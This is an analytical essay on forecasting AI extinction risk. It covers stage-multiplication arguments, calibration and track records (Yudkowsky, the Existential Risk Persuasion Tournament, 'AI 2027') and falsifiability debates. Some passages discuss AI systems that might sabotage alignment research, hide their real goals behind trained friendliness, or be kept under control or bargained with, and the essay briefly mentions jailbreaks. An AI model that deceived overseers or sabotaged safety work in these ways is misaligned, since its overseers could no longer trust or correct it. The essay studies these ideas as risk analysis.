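Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason in stages. His other target was Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of later revival) would work by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had considered only one route because he thought it far more likely than the others. He took Yudkowsky's post to describe a way to get a prediction wrong, and wanted to see more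 examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader answered that conditioning is harder than Kaufman made it sound. If the early steps of cryonics went well, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would improve the odds of most of the later steps.

Kaufman has the stronger argument about the method. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and the faults Yudkowsky lists are in the numbers people put into it. Trump's nomination can't show that the method is doomed, because a forecaster who gives events a 2% chance should expect about one in fifty of them to happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and calmer version of Yudkowsky's argument, concedes that Silver's low initial estimate may not have been a mistake, and says the likely error was in his figures for the later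 stages. People can also make the opposite mistake and not multiply when they should. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people often do this with independent events, and suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three faults in his reply to the review. Harms objects most to a remark that many of the steps are considerably uncertain if we take "the outside view" on each one, judging it by general experience instead of by its details. By that method, he says, you could divide the next century into years, give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, and get a 63% chance that it kills everyone. Nobody has any particular reason to choose 99% for a given year, such as 2093, but the product depends heavily on that figure.

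Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and said he was conditioning on the earlier failures. This is hard to check from his numbers. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of success, and gives better methods the same 70% chance if ordinary training fails, even though that failure should be evidence that alignment is harder than he thought. He may have started with a higher figure for the better methods, say 85%, and lowered it to 70%, but he doesn't say so. If the right figure after such a failure were 50%, his total risk estimate would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%.

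Harms has good reason to doubt the 2.6%, but much weaker grounds for rejecting the other conclusion, that nobody should be nearly certain. To justify near-certainty, pessimists need to show that each stage is almost certain to go wrong once the earlier ones have, or that there are many other ways to die.

### How the choice of stages moves the total

Harms thinks AI could also lead to catastrophe in other ways. People might use an obedient superintelligence to commit some horrific act. A single power-hungry AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned. Humans might gradually lose control as they compete with AI or change themselves to keep up, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment at about 8%, three times his figure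 for misalignment. Carlsmith likewise called his total a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because someone might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Listing many possible routes to disaster can make its estimated probability too high, just as listing many required stages can make it too low. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If a writer names ten independent routes and the reader gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. At 2% each, it would be 18%, and the reader may have had no better reason for choosing 10% than 2%.

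The estimate also depends on how people divide the argument into stages. Bentham's Bulldog asks about alignment by default and alignment by effort separately, and his answers imply only a 9% chance that both fail. Someone with his general outlook might easily say 30% if asked directly how likely it is that nobody solves alignment in time, which would make the overall risk estimate 8.6%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers most of the same points as Carlsmith but adds a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Neither is the single natural way to divide the argument, and each tends to produce slightly different numbers.

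Using too few premises can make the pessimists' conclusion seem more likely than it is. "All existing plans are clearly doomed" is a single premise, but it requires every plan to fail. If there were five plans and each had an independent 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five would fail would be 59%. Pessimists can answer that the plans aren't independent because they would all fail for the same underlying reason. That may be true, but then that reason has to be nearly certain. Carlsmith warned that compressing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold.

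The estimated chance of disaster depends most on whether each factor is treated as a safeguard or a requirement. Suppose there are five independent factors, such as technical success or responsible companies, and each has an 80% chance of turning out well. If any one of them is enough to save humanity, the chance of disaster is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. With the same estimates, if humanity needs all five, the chance of disaster is 67%. Bentham's Bulldog writes as though each factor were a safeguard. But a working alignment method doesn't help if a company decides it costs too much to use, so his 70% for better methods has to include the chance that developers will use them.

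### MacAskill and Bensinger on sufficiency

The same problem came up in 2025, when MacAskill posted a short, critical review of the book and Bensinger replied. Bensinger listed what he thought MacAskill had to believe: that researchers could solve alignment with the help of AI too weak to be dangerous, that they would have enough time to do it, that the most careful companies wouldn't make any important mistake, that the least careful ones would be competent too or someone would stop them, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence would use it wisely. Bensinger thought that by MacAskill's own account the plan would fail if any of these were false.

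Bensinger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and avoided multiplying the premises' probabilities. He said only that the premises looked dicey as a collection and that it was hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them. This is a good argument against anyone who is nearly sure that things will go well. If survival also needs several things to go right, an optimist who gives each of five requirements a 90% chance and multiplies them gets a 59% chance of survival.

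It was a poor argument against MacAskill, because he didn't hold several of the beliefs on the list. He expected people to make serious mistakes with the future even if they solved alignment, and he had no objection to governments monitoring the computing power that AI companies use. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris called Bensinger's description a straw man. Bensinger conceded that he had misread MacAskill and had been "overconfident in my main guess", though he also blamed the review for playing down MacAskill's worries. MacAskill admitted that he had worded one sentence about regulation badly.

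Bensinger had also stressed that MIRI considers present safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this work could include help from AI systems near human level, and extra time gained by keeping misaligned systems under control or making deals with them. He asked how anyone could be so sure that all of this would be insufficient and that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference.

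Bensinger gives an answer in his original post, partly paraphrased from a conversation with someone at MIRI. He argues that researchers can currently do little more than patch misbehaviour without understanding its causes, and that a deeper understanding probably takes a lot of intelligence. An AI smart enough to do that research would probably also notice that its own preferences conflict with human flourishing, and it might then refuse to help or sabotage the work. Other AIs would be as stumped as the humans, or confidently wrong.

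This is a serious reason to doubt that AI assistants will rescue the field. But it assumes that an AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for alignment research, which Bensinger himself says is "probably" true. Bentham's Bulldog asks why AI couldn't become useful first, and why humans couldn't check the assistants' work even if some of them were misaligned. The pessimists need good answers to both questions, and a premise that is "probably" true is too weak to support 95% confidence.

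A reader reversed MacAskill's question, asking why anyone should be confident that present work *is* sufficient. That would be a fair challenge to someone who put the risk at 0.1%, but MacAskill's example range went up to 40%, and someone at 40% isn't confident that the work is sufficient. He only needs a substantial chance of success to reject the claim that failure is nearly certain. For the same reason, as MacAskill pointed out, Bensinger's case for at least a 10% chance of ruin did not reduce their disagreement about the book's thesis.

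### Doubting the argument as a whole

People can also be wrong about an argument in ways that don't show up in any premise they have listed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in calculations of very small risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

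P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

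They were worried about estimates that are too low, but they note that the effect is symmetric, so doubt also pulls down extremely high estimates, as it did for the advocate in the previous section who ended up at 92%. The formula can also show how sure of an argument someone has to be. Suppose a pessimist's argument, if sound, makes disaster 99% likely, and that the risk would be 10% if the argument turned out to be unsound. To reach an overall credence of 95%, the confidence *a* that she has in the argument must satisfy

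0.99*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*) = 0.95

which gives *a* = 0.85 ÷ 0.89, or about 95.5%. The table shows the confidence needed for other totals, and what happens if she thinks the risk would still be 50% without the argument.

| Overall credence in disaster | Confidence needed if the risk is otherwise 10% | Confidence needed if it is otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 75% | 73% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
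| 95% | 95.5% | 92% |
| 98% | 99% | 98% |

A flaw in one argument for doom doesn't make AI safe, so a pessimist can reasonably put the risk high even if that argument fails. Harms's unknown dangers are one reason to do so. But this does little to support the highest estimates. Even if the pessimist thinks the risk would still be 50% if the argument failed, she has to be 92% sure that the argument is sound to reach an overall estimate of 95%.

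It is hard to be that sure of an informal argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail through a faulty theory, a faulty model or faulty calculations. The book contains little calculation, so most of the doubt is about its theory and its model. Roughly, the theory is that powerful agents with unintended goals would get rid of humans, and the model is that training by anything like present methods will produce such agents. Someone who is 98% sure of the theory and, given the theory, 97.5% sure of the model only just reaches the required 95.5%. The asteroid researchers from the previous section can claim this much confidence because the theory of gravity they rely on has been tested on thousands of other bodies.

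However, using the formula counts the same doubt twice if someone has already lowered their credence in a premise because the reasoning behind it may be faulty. Critics should use it only for errors that the premise-by-premise estimate leaves out, such as a missing premise or a bad choice of stages.

The same calculation also counts against extremely low estimates. LeCun's was below 0.01%. Suppose he has an argument that rules out extinction if it is sound, and the risk is 10% if it isn't. To stay under 0.01%, he has to put the chance of a flaw below one in a thousand. With a 5% chance of a flaw, his estimate should be 0.5%, more than fifty times higher than the one he gave. Bentham's Bulldog, who sees this asymmetry in his own case, observes that if someone at 1% gives a 2% chance to the view that the right figure is 30%, and an 8% chance to the view that it is zero, their estimate rises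 to 1.5%.

A pessimist can reach 95% credence without being that sure of any single argument if she has more than one. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all her arguments are flawed. If two such arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 4%, and with the same figures as before her credence comes to just over 95%. But each argument has to support the whole conclusion on its own. Arguments that AI will have alien goals and that it would win a war against humans don't meet this condition, because they support different steps of the same case. Adding the comparison with evolution to more general reasoning about training doesn't help much either, since both support the same claim about unintended goals.

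Harms attributes the pessimism of people at MIRI, himself included, to many years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a non-expert who reads the book and ends up as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because no single book on such a controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident. This view is reasonable, and it concedes much of what critics like MacAskill say about the book's arguments.

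How much the failed search should count depends on how likely it was to fail anyway. If nobody can solve alignment in time, the search was certain to fail. If people will solve it later, with better tools and many more researchers, the early attempts might still have had, say, a 70% chance of failing. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, which would raise someone's confidence that nobody can solve alignment in time from 50% to 59%. MIRI's researchers may have learned much more than that they failed, such as why whole families of methods can't work. Findings like that could justify far more confidence, but critics would need to see them in enough detail to check them for flaws.

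## Track records and calibration

Few readers can check every step of the case for doom, but they can check how well the people who make it have predicted other things. Psychologists measure overconfidence similarly, by comparing what people believe with what turns out to be true. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy complained that their colleagues were using one word for three errors. Overestimation is thinking that you did better, or can do more, than is the case. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that you are better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

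People can make one of these errors without the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard quizzes people tended to overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low against everyone else, and that on easy quizzes they tended to do the opposite. An advocate who gives extinction a 95% chance on evidence that supports only 30% is overprecise. If he also believes that hardly anybody else understands the problem, he may be overplacing himself, but proving that wouldn't show that his 95% is too high.

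Researchers often measure overprecision by asking people factual questions, such as how long the Nile is, and having them give ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of her ranges will contain the right answer. Most people's ranges contain it much less often.

### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no events, the most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

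Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 95% forecast scores 0.9025 and a 70% forecast scores 0.49. If it does happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.09. The 95% forecast therefore does better by 0.0875 when the event happens and worse by 0.4125 when it doesn't. Over many such forecasts, the 95% forecaster will score better than the 70% forecaster only if more than 82.5% of the events happen.

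One bad score proves little, since someone who is perfectly calibrated at 95% will still get 0.9025 on one forecast in twenty.

An extinction forecast can't be tested fairly even once. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 95% chance and another gives it 5%. If humanity is still here in 2101, the pessimist's Brier score will be 0.9025 and the optimist's 0.0025, where lower is better. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Any score people see will therefore favour the optimist, even if the risk really was 95% and humanity was lucky. The book's conditional thesis is harder still to score, because if governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence, its prediction will never be tested. Forecasters can therefore be scored only on their other predictions, such as when a technology would arrive or how well AI would do on a test.

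### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, reviewed Yudkowsky's record in 2022 because he thought too many people were accepting on trust that doom was nearly certain. He picked six cases, and the two clearest failures are also the oldest. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly and soon and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team was also designing a programming language, Flare, and promised in its documentation that it would solve problems programmers couldn't realistically solve in any other language.

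Yudkowsky hedged some of his early forecasts more than others. In the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, he offered "no later than 2010" as his own guess for the arrival of nanotechnology, but he described deliberate misuse of it as a virtual certainty. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), a separate document, contains more hedging about dates. In it, he named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and proposed to outrace it by building a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. He said that 2010 was the probable deadline, not the most likely date, that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, and that nobody could count on having until 2020. Later in the document he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005, and he discussed building space stations so that some humans would survive a nanotechnological war. The 2001 forecast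 gave a range from 2005 to 2020 and came with a warning that it was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast failed, but only part of it has been tested. Yudkowsky was wrong about when such machines would exist. Nobody has built them, so whether they would have killed everyone is still unknown. The failure is direct evidence about how well he predicts when a technology will arrive, but much weaker evidence about how well he predicts what it would do. It still matters for the 99.5% estimate he gave Kevin Roose, which depends on both.

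Many others also got their dates wrong. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 study, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, which researchers at the organisation that later became MIRI had collected. The experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. The study also found support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away.

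The next case comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with a few deep insights might build, in a basement, an AI that could rewrite its own code and soon overtake the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since turned out to be central to progress. Garfinkel also cites a passage about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. However, he concedes in a footnote that the number was Hanson's, and that Yudkowsky had replied that it didn't sound right except for the last stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson erred too in the debate, praising Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written knowledge that now looks like a dead end.

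Two more of Garfinkel's cases concern Yudkowsky's arguments. Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky's case for AI risk in the early 2010s had gaps too large to support the roughly 50% credence that Yudkowsky recalls having then. He also thinks that Yudkowsky later relied too much on theorems about how a rational agent must choose between gambles. As Garfinkel acknowledges, these count as failures only if his criticisms are right. They therefore can't serve as independent evidence of bad judgment. Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account.

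### Whether the sample is fair

Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would surely look better. This selection is a serious weakness in his argument, because measuring calibration requires counting successes as well as failures. Someone who made a hundred predictions at 90% confidence and got ten wrong would be perfectly calibrated, but a critic could still fill an article with six of the failures.

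Garfinkel later explained that he had first meant to make a stronger claim, that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. Six beliefs of that kind would be a much better sample than six stray remarks, because Yudkowsky would have thought hardest about them. But Garfinkel dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it. He also accepted that he hadn't argued enough for his conclusion about deference, though he still thought the record suggested a substantial bias.

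Others objected that Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999 and has since disowned his early work. Garfinkel answers that twenty isn't very young, that Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about the subject, and that the old belief closely resembles the new one. A disowned prediction still belongs in the record, but a forecaster should get credit for learning from it. Yudkowsky has conceded that one of his 1999 forecasts was plainly wrong and came from bad thinking, but he was writing about dates, not about how sure anyone should be that a technology will be lethal.

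The best reply came from a critic who commented under the review that for someone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who never make a bold claim never get one wrong. This critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for it and then still give his outlook a lot of weight. He imagined a reader who puts some of Yudkowsky's key claims at 10% when Yudkowsky puts them at 90%. The reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give that 30% of the weight, and keep 70% for her own view:

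0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 20.5%

Her credence doubles, but it stays far below 90%. Even one of Yudkowsky's stronger defenders, then, doesn't think that anyone should adopt his numbers.

Garfinkel replied, correctly, that an unusually original thinker's probabilities do not necessarily deserve unusual weight. Yudkowsky was warning about misaligned AI when few others were, and the critic points out that the effective altruism community has moved strongly toward his view over the past decade. Yudkowsky deserves credit for seeing early that the risk was worth studying. But someone who thought the risk was 10% could have seen that just as early, so his foresight does little to show that 95% is right.

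### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor used as evidence against relying on subjective forecasts, avoids the problem of selection. Its 169 participants recorded their answers to the same questions in advance, so nobody could choose afterwards which forecasts to remember. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risk or on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

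From June to October 2022, participants worked through four stages. They first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and in the last stage each team could read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that made others more accurate. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so on the distant questions participants also had to predict what the other forecasters would say.

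All of this hardly narrowed the gap on extinction from AI. The AI experts ended at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. (In a later exercise with 22 people who already disagreed, the Forecasting Research Institute recorded 20% on one side and 0.12% on the other.) If each group had thought the other could judge the question equally well, both should have moved towards the middle. Presumably each thought its own judgment was better, in which case at least one group was overplacing itself.

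Neither group's forecasts give much support to the most confident pessimists. An estimate of 95% is more than thirty times the median among the AI experts, who had agreed to spend months thinking about existential risk.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But individual participants failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that wasn't enough to show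 that the median beat extending the trend.

The results on AI were much more lopsided. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the level of performance that AI systems later reached.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
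| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who worried less about extinction, underestimated it more. On the Olympiad, which Christiano and Yudkowsky also bet on, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% earns 0.84. The score penalizes misplaced near-certainty equally, whether the forecaster expected the event to happen or not.

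The same general improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they were independent, their probabilities could be multiplied, and the four together would be more than 60 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

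The climate questions give another reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute found that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both questions. They seem to have expected more change than the superforecasters in general, which made them less accurate on green technology but helped them on AI, where change came quickly. That tendency would produce this pattern even if the experts had no special insight into AI.

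### The grading of "AI 2027"

At least one group of advocates has overestimated how fast AI would progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills humanity. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast.

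In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a steady 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, or until around March 2028. This calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so an early delay could grow or shrink. Still, an error of a year or so is small compared with the gap between forecasts of superintelligence this decade and forecasts of it after 2050.

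The authors deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and then grading them in public. But they graded the predictions themselves, and combining many predictions into one percentage requires deciding how much each should count. The scenario also can't have a Brier score, since it is a single story without probabilities. Readers who took it as a forecast that these things would happen on these dates assumed a precision that the authors hadn't claimed.

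The two sets of results are compatible. Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025, and in the spring of 2025 some of the most worried advocates overestimated how far it would progress in the rest of that year. A critic who cites only AI 2027 can make the advocates seem to always exaggerate, and an advocate can make the sceptics seem to always miss what is coming by citing only the Olympiad.

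### From capabilities to catastrophe

Almost all of these results concern what AI can do, but the dispute is mostly about what will happen to humanity if AI becomes far more capable.

Forecasts of test scores and dates bear mainly on whether anyone will build superintelligence, and much less on whether it would kill everyone. Suppose a superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 0.38% because she thought superintelligence was 10% likely by then and, if built, 3.8% likely to kill everyone. If the Olympiad and several other surprises led her to raise the 10% to 95%, her estimate of the risk should rise almost tenfold, to 3.6%, slightly above the AI experts' median. But surprises about capabilities could not raise it above 3.8% unless they also changed her mind about whether superintelligence would be lethal.

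They might change it somewhat. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to react, so someone who was counting on that time should also raise her estimate of how likely superintelligence is to be lethal. How much she should raise it depends on how useful she expected that time to be, which no test of mathematical skill can measure.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament had close to zero correlation with their beliefs about each of the long-term risks. If good short-term forecasters also had better judgment about extinction, and the risk were in fact high (or low), the more accurate participants might be expected to lean that way. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't carry over, because there were just 38 questions, many had nothing to do with AI, and the participants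 differed little in skill. Luck affected the scores so much that a real connection could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, neither side can claim that the most accurate forecasters favored its view.

The scoring may also have favoured people who tend to expect little change. Predicting no change did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, or quantities that move slowly. Someone who always predicts no change will score well on such questions but fail to foresee an unprecedented disaster. A forecaster who always expects disaster would predict that one, but would also raise many false alarms.

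A person's degree of overprecision does seem likely to carry over from one subject to another. If only 70% of someone's 95% predictions about technology come true, it would be odd to accept her 95% about extinction at face value, since she has never had any feedback on that subject. Measuring overprecision is the most useful thing a track record could do, but almost no one in the dispute has the record needed. Garfinkel's six cases are too few and too selective to yield a percentage for Yudkowsky. LeCun has no such record to support his estimate of less than 0.01% either, and testing a number that low by counting outcomes would require tens of thousands of comparable forecasts.

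More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about existential risk. Most of the AI questions it mentions concern technical milestones, research spending and employment, so a group could forecast all of them accurately without showing that it can judge whether a superintelligence would want to kill people.

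## Whether the claims can be tested

Results on mathematics tests can't show whether a superintelligence would kill anyone, so critics have asked what evidence could show it before somebody builds one. In a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen called the position of people who fear AI unscientific. He asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He complained that the reply was mostly "You can't prove it won't happen!" His firm had recently been investing in AI start-ups, according to Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023).

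Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, turned the demand into a detailed charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They founded Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest too, and their essay opens by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world. That interest gives readers reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

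The essay complains that Yudkowsky and Soares draw no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence from their theory of how training shapes an AI's motives. It also says that they did not predict that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and that when it was, they argued that their theory had been compatible with this all along. Its third complaint is that they discount the good behaviour of present systems because developers train the systems to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could explain away anybody's good behaviour like this. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone, but that theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

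Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, and ask only for a theory with some support from things people can check now. But they also write that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch an AI doing so. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and is failing the test, so it can't also be compatible with every possible observation. Both complaints can hold only if Yudkowsky and Soares once had a view that implied more misbehaviour by now, and loosened it when the misbehaviour didn't come. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether that happened or whether the view was always too vague to imply anything.

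### Three meanings of "untestable"

The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can be tested in principle. It is false if a company builds superintelligence with present techniques and even one person survives. If it is true, nobody would be left to confirm it. The thesis also sets no time limit, so a determined believer could always say that the deaths are still to come.

With other claims, the decisive test comes too late to be useful. You can't be certain that a particular parachute will open until you jump with it, but you can get some evidence beforehand by inspecting the stitching and testing other parachutes from the same factory. The book's thesis is a claim of this kind, and much of the dispute is about whether present AI systems are similar enough to the one the book warns about for tests on them to be informative.

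Other claims seem testable but are too vague. For example, almost any odd output would fit the claim that AIs will have strange drives, and the claim does not specify how many odd outputs to expect if it were false. People who make such claims can fix them by stating more exactly what they expect to see.

Barnett and colleagues call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that it makes predictions only about superintelligence. Those predictions can be tested, but only once superintelligence exists. Their complaint that the theory explains things after the fact is an objection to its vagueness. Advocates can answer that objection by being more specific, but they still can't run the decisive test in advance.

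Hardly any early observation would flatly contradict a claim about what will *probably* happen later, so it is fairer to ask for an observation that would be more likely if the claim were false than if it were true.

### Evidence has to count both ways

If seeing something would raise your credence in a claim, then looking for it and not finding it has to lower your credence. Bayesians call this rule conservation of expected evidence. For a claim H and a possible observation E, it says

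P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Your present credence is the average of the credences you might have after seeing the result, weighted by how likely you think each result is. An average can't be lower than every number in it, so the two possible results can't both raise your credence.

Suppose someone gives a pessimistic theory a 50% chance of being true. She thinks AI systems have an 80% chance of misbehaving seriously in some test if the theory is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. Her overall probability of misbehaviour is therefore 65%. If she sees it, her credence in the theory rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or about 62%. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.35, or about 29%. The fall is bigger than the rise because she expected misbehaviour, and a less expected result changes her credence more. The average of the two credences, weighted by the probability of each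 result, is the 50% she began with.

The rule doesn't require good and bad behaviour to be equally informative. The table starts from 50% each time and changes only how likely misbehaviour is.

| Chance of misbehaviour if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Credence after misbehaviour | Credence after good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
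| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A pessimist who thinks dangerous AI systems will nearly always hide that they are dangerous has numbers like those in the 10% row. She can reasonably treat a single case of misbehaviour as alarming and a single case of good behaviour as almost worthless evidence, but she must admit that her theory didn't lead her to expect the misbehaviour. If she says afterwards that she predicted it, she is using the 80% row, and she would have had to lower her credence to 29% if she had seen good behaviour instead.

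Evidence from good behaviour also accumulates. With the numbers in the 10% row, ten independent tests with no misbehaviour would lower her estimate from 50% to about 28%. Real tests are far from independent, since an AI that could hide its goals in one could probably hide them in the next, so her estimate would still fall, but by less.

By the same rule, MIRI's pessimism could always have been tested in at least one way. If years of failing to solve alignment made Harms and his colleagues more pessimistic, success would have had to make them less pessimistic.

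### What good behaviour is worth

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares defend giving little weight to an AI's friendly behavior. On the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that an AI's insistence that it is friendly reveals little about what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". They say that training a language model to play a grizzled sea captain doesn't turn it into one. On another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it might act that way for many reasons.

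The cookie analogy doesn't refute this. If an office fired anyone who didn't bring in cookies and smile, a coworker's cookies would be poor evidence that he is generous. He would still almost certainly not be a poisoner, because hardly any coworkers are. Barnett and colleagues rely on that background knowledge, but nobody has observed enough superintelligences to know how many are murderous. The analogy depends on a very low starting probability of murderous intent, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

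The analogy works much better against another of the supplement's claims, that most goals that could lead an AI to play at being nice would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues point out that you could also say most possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous. Counting possible motives doesn't show how probable each one is. Concluding that a bad goal is likely because many bad goals would fit the behaviour requires an argument about what training tends to produce.

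How strongly an AI's good behaviour counts as evidence of friendliness depends on whether training would have produced that behaviour anyway. A polite answer to an ordinary question is very weak evidence. But millions of people use AI every day in situations that, as Barnett and colleagues note, never appeared in the training data, and developers couldn't have trained the right response to each one. If AIs only seemed friendly and had other drives underneath, failures should become more common as situations get further from training. The supplement recommends almost the same test when it tells readers to look at how AIs behave in strange and high-pressure environments. The two sides therefore agree on roughly where to look, and a consistent lack of failures there would be real evidence against the pessimists.

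However, they disagree about which strange environments count. The supplement cites jailbreaks, which are inputs that people design to make an AI break its rules. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate in an environment of inputs chosen to make it fail. That is a sensible objection to citing jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover failures that nobody was trying to cause.

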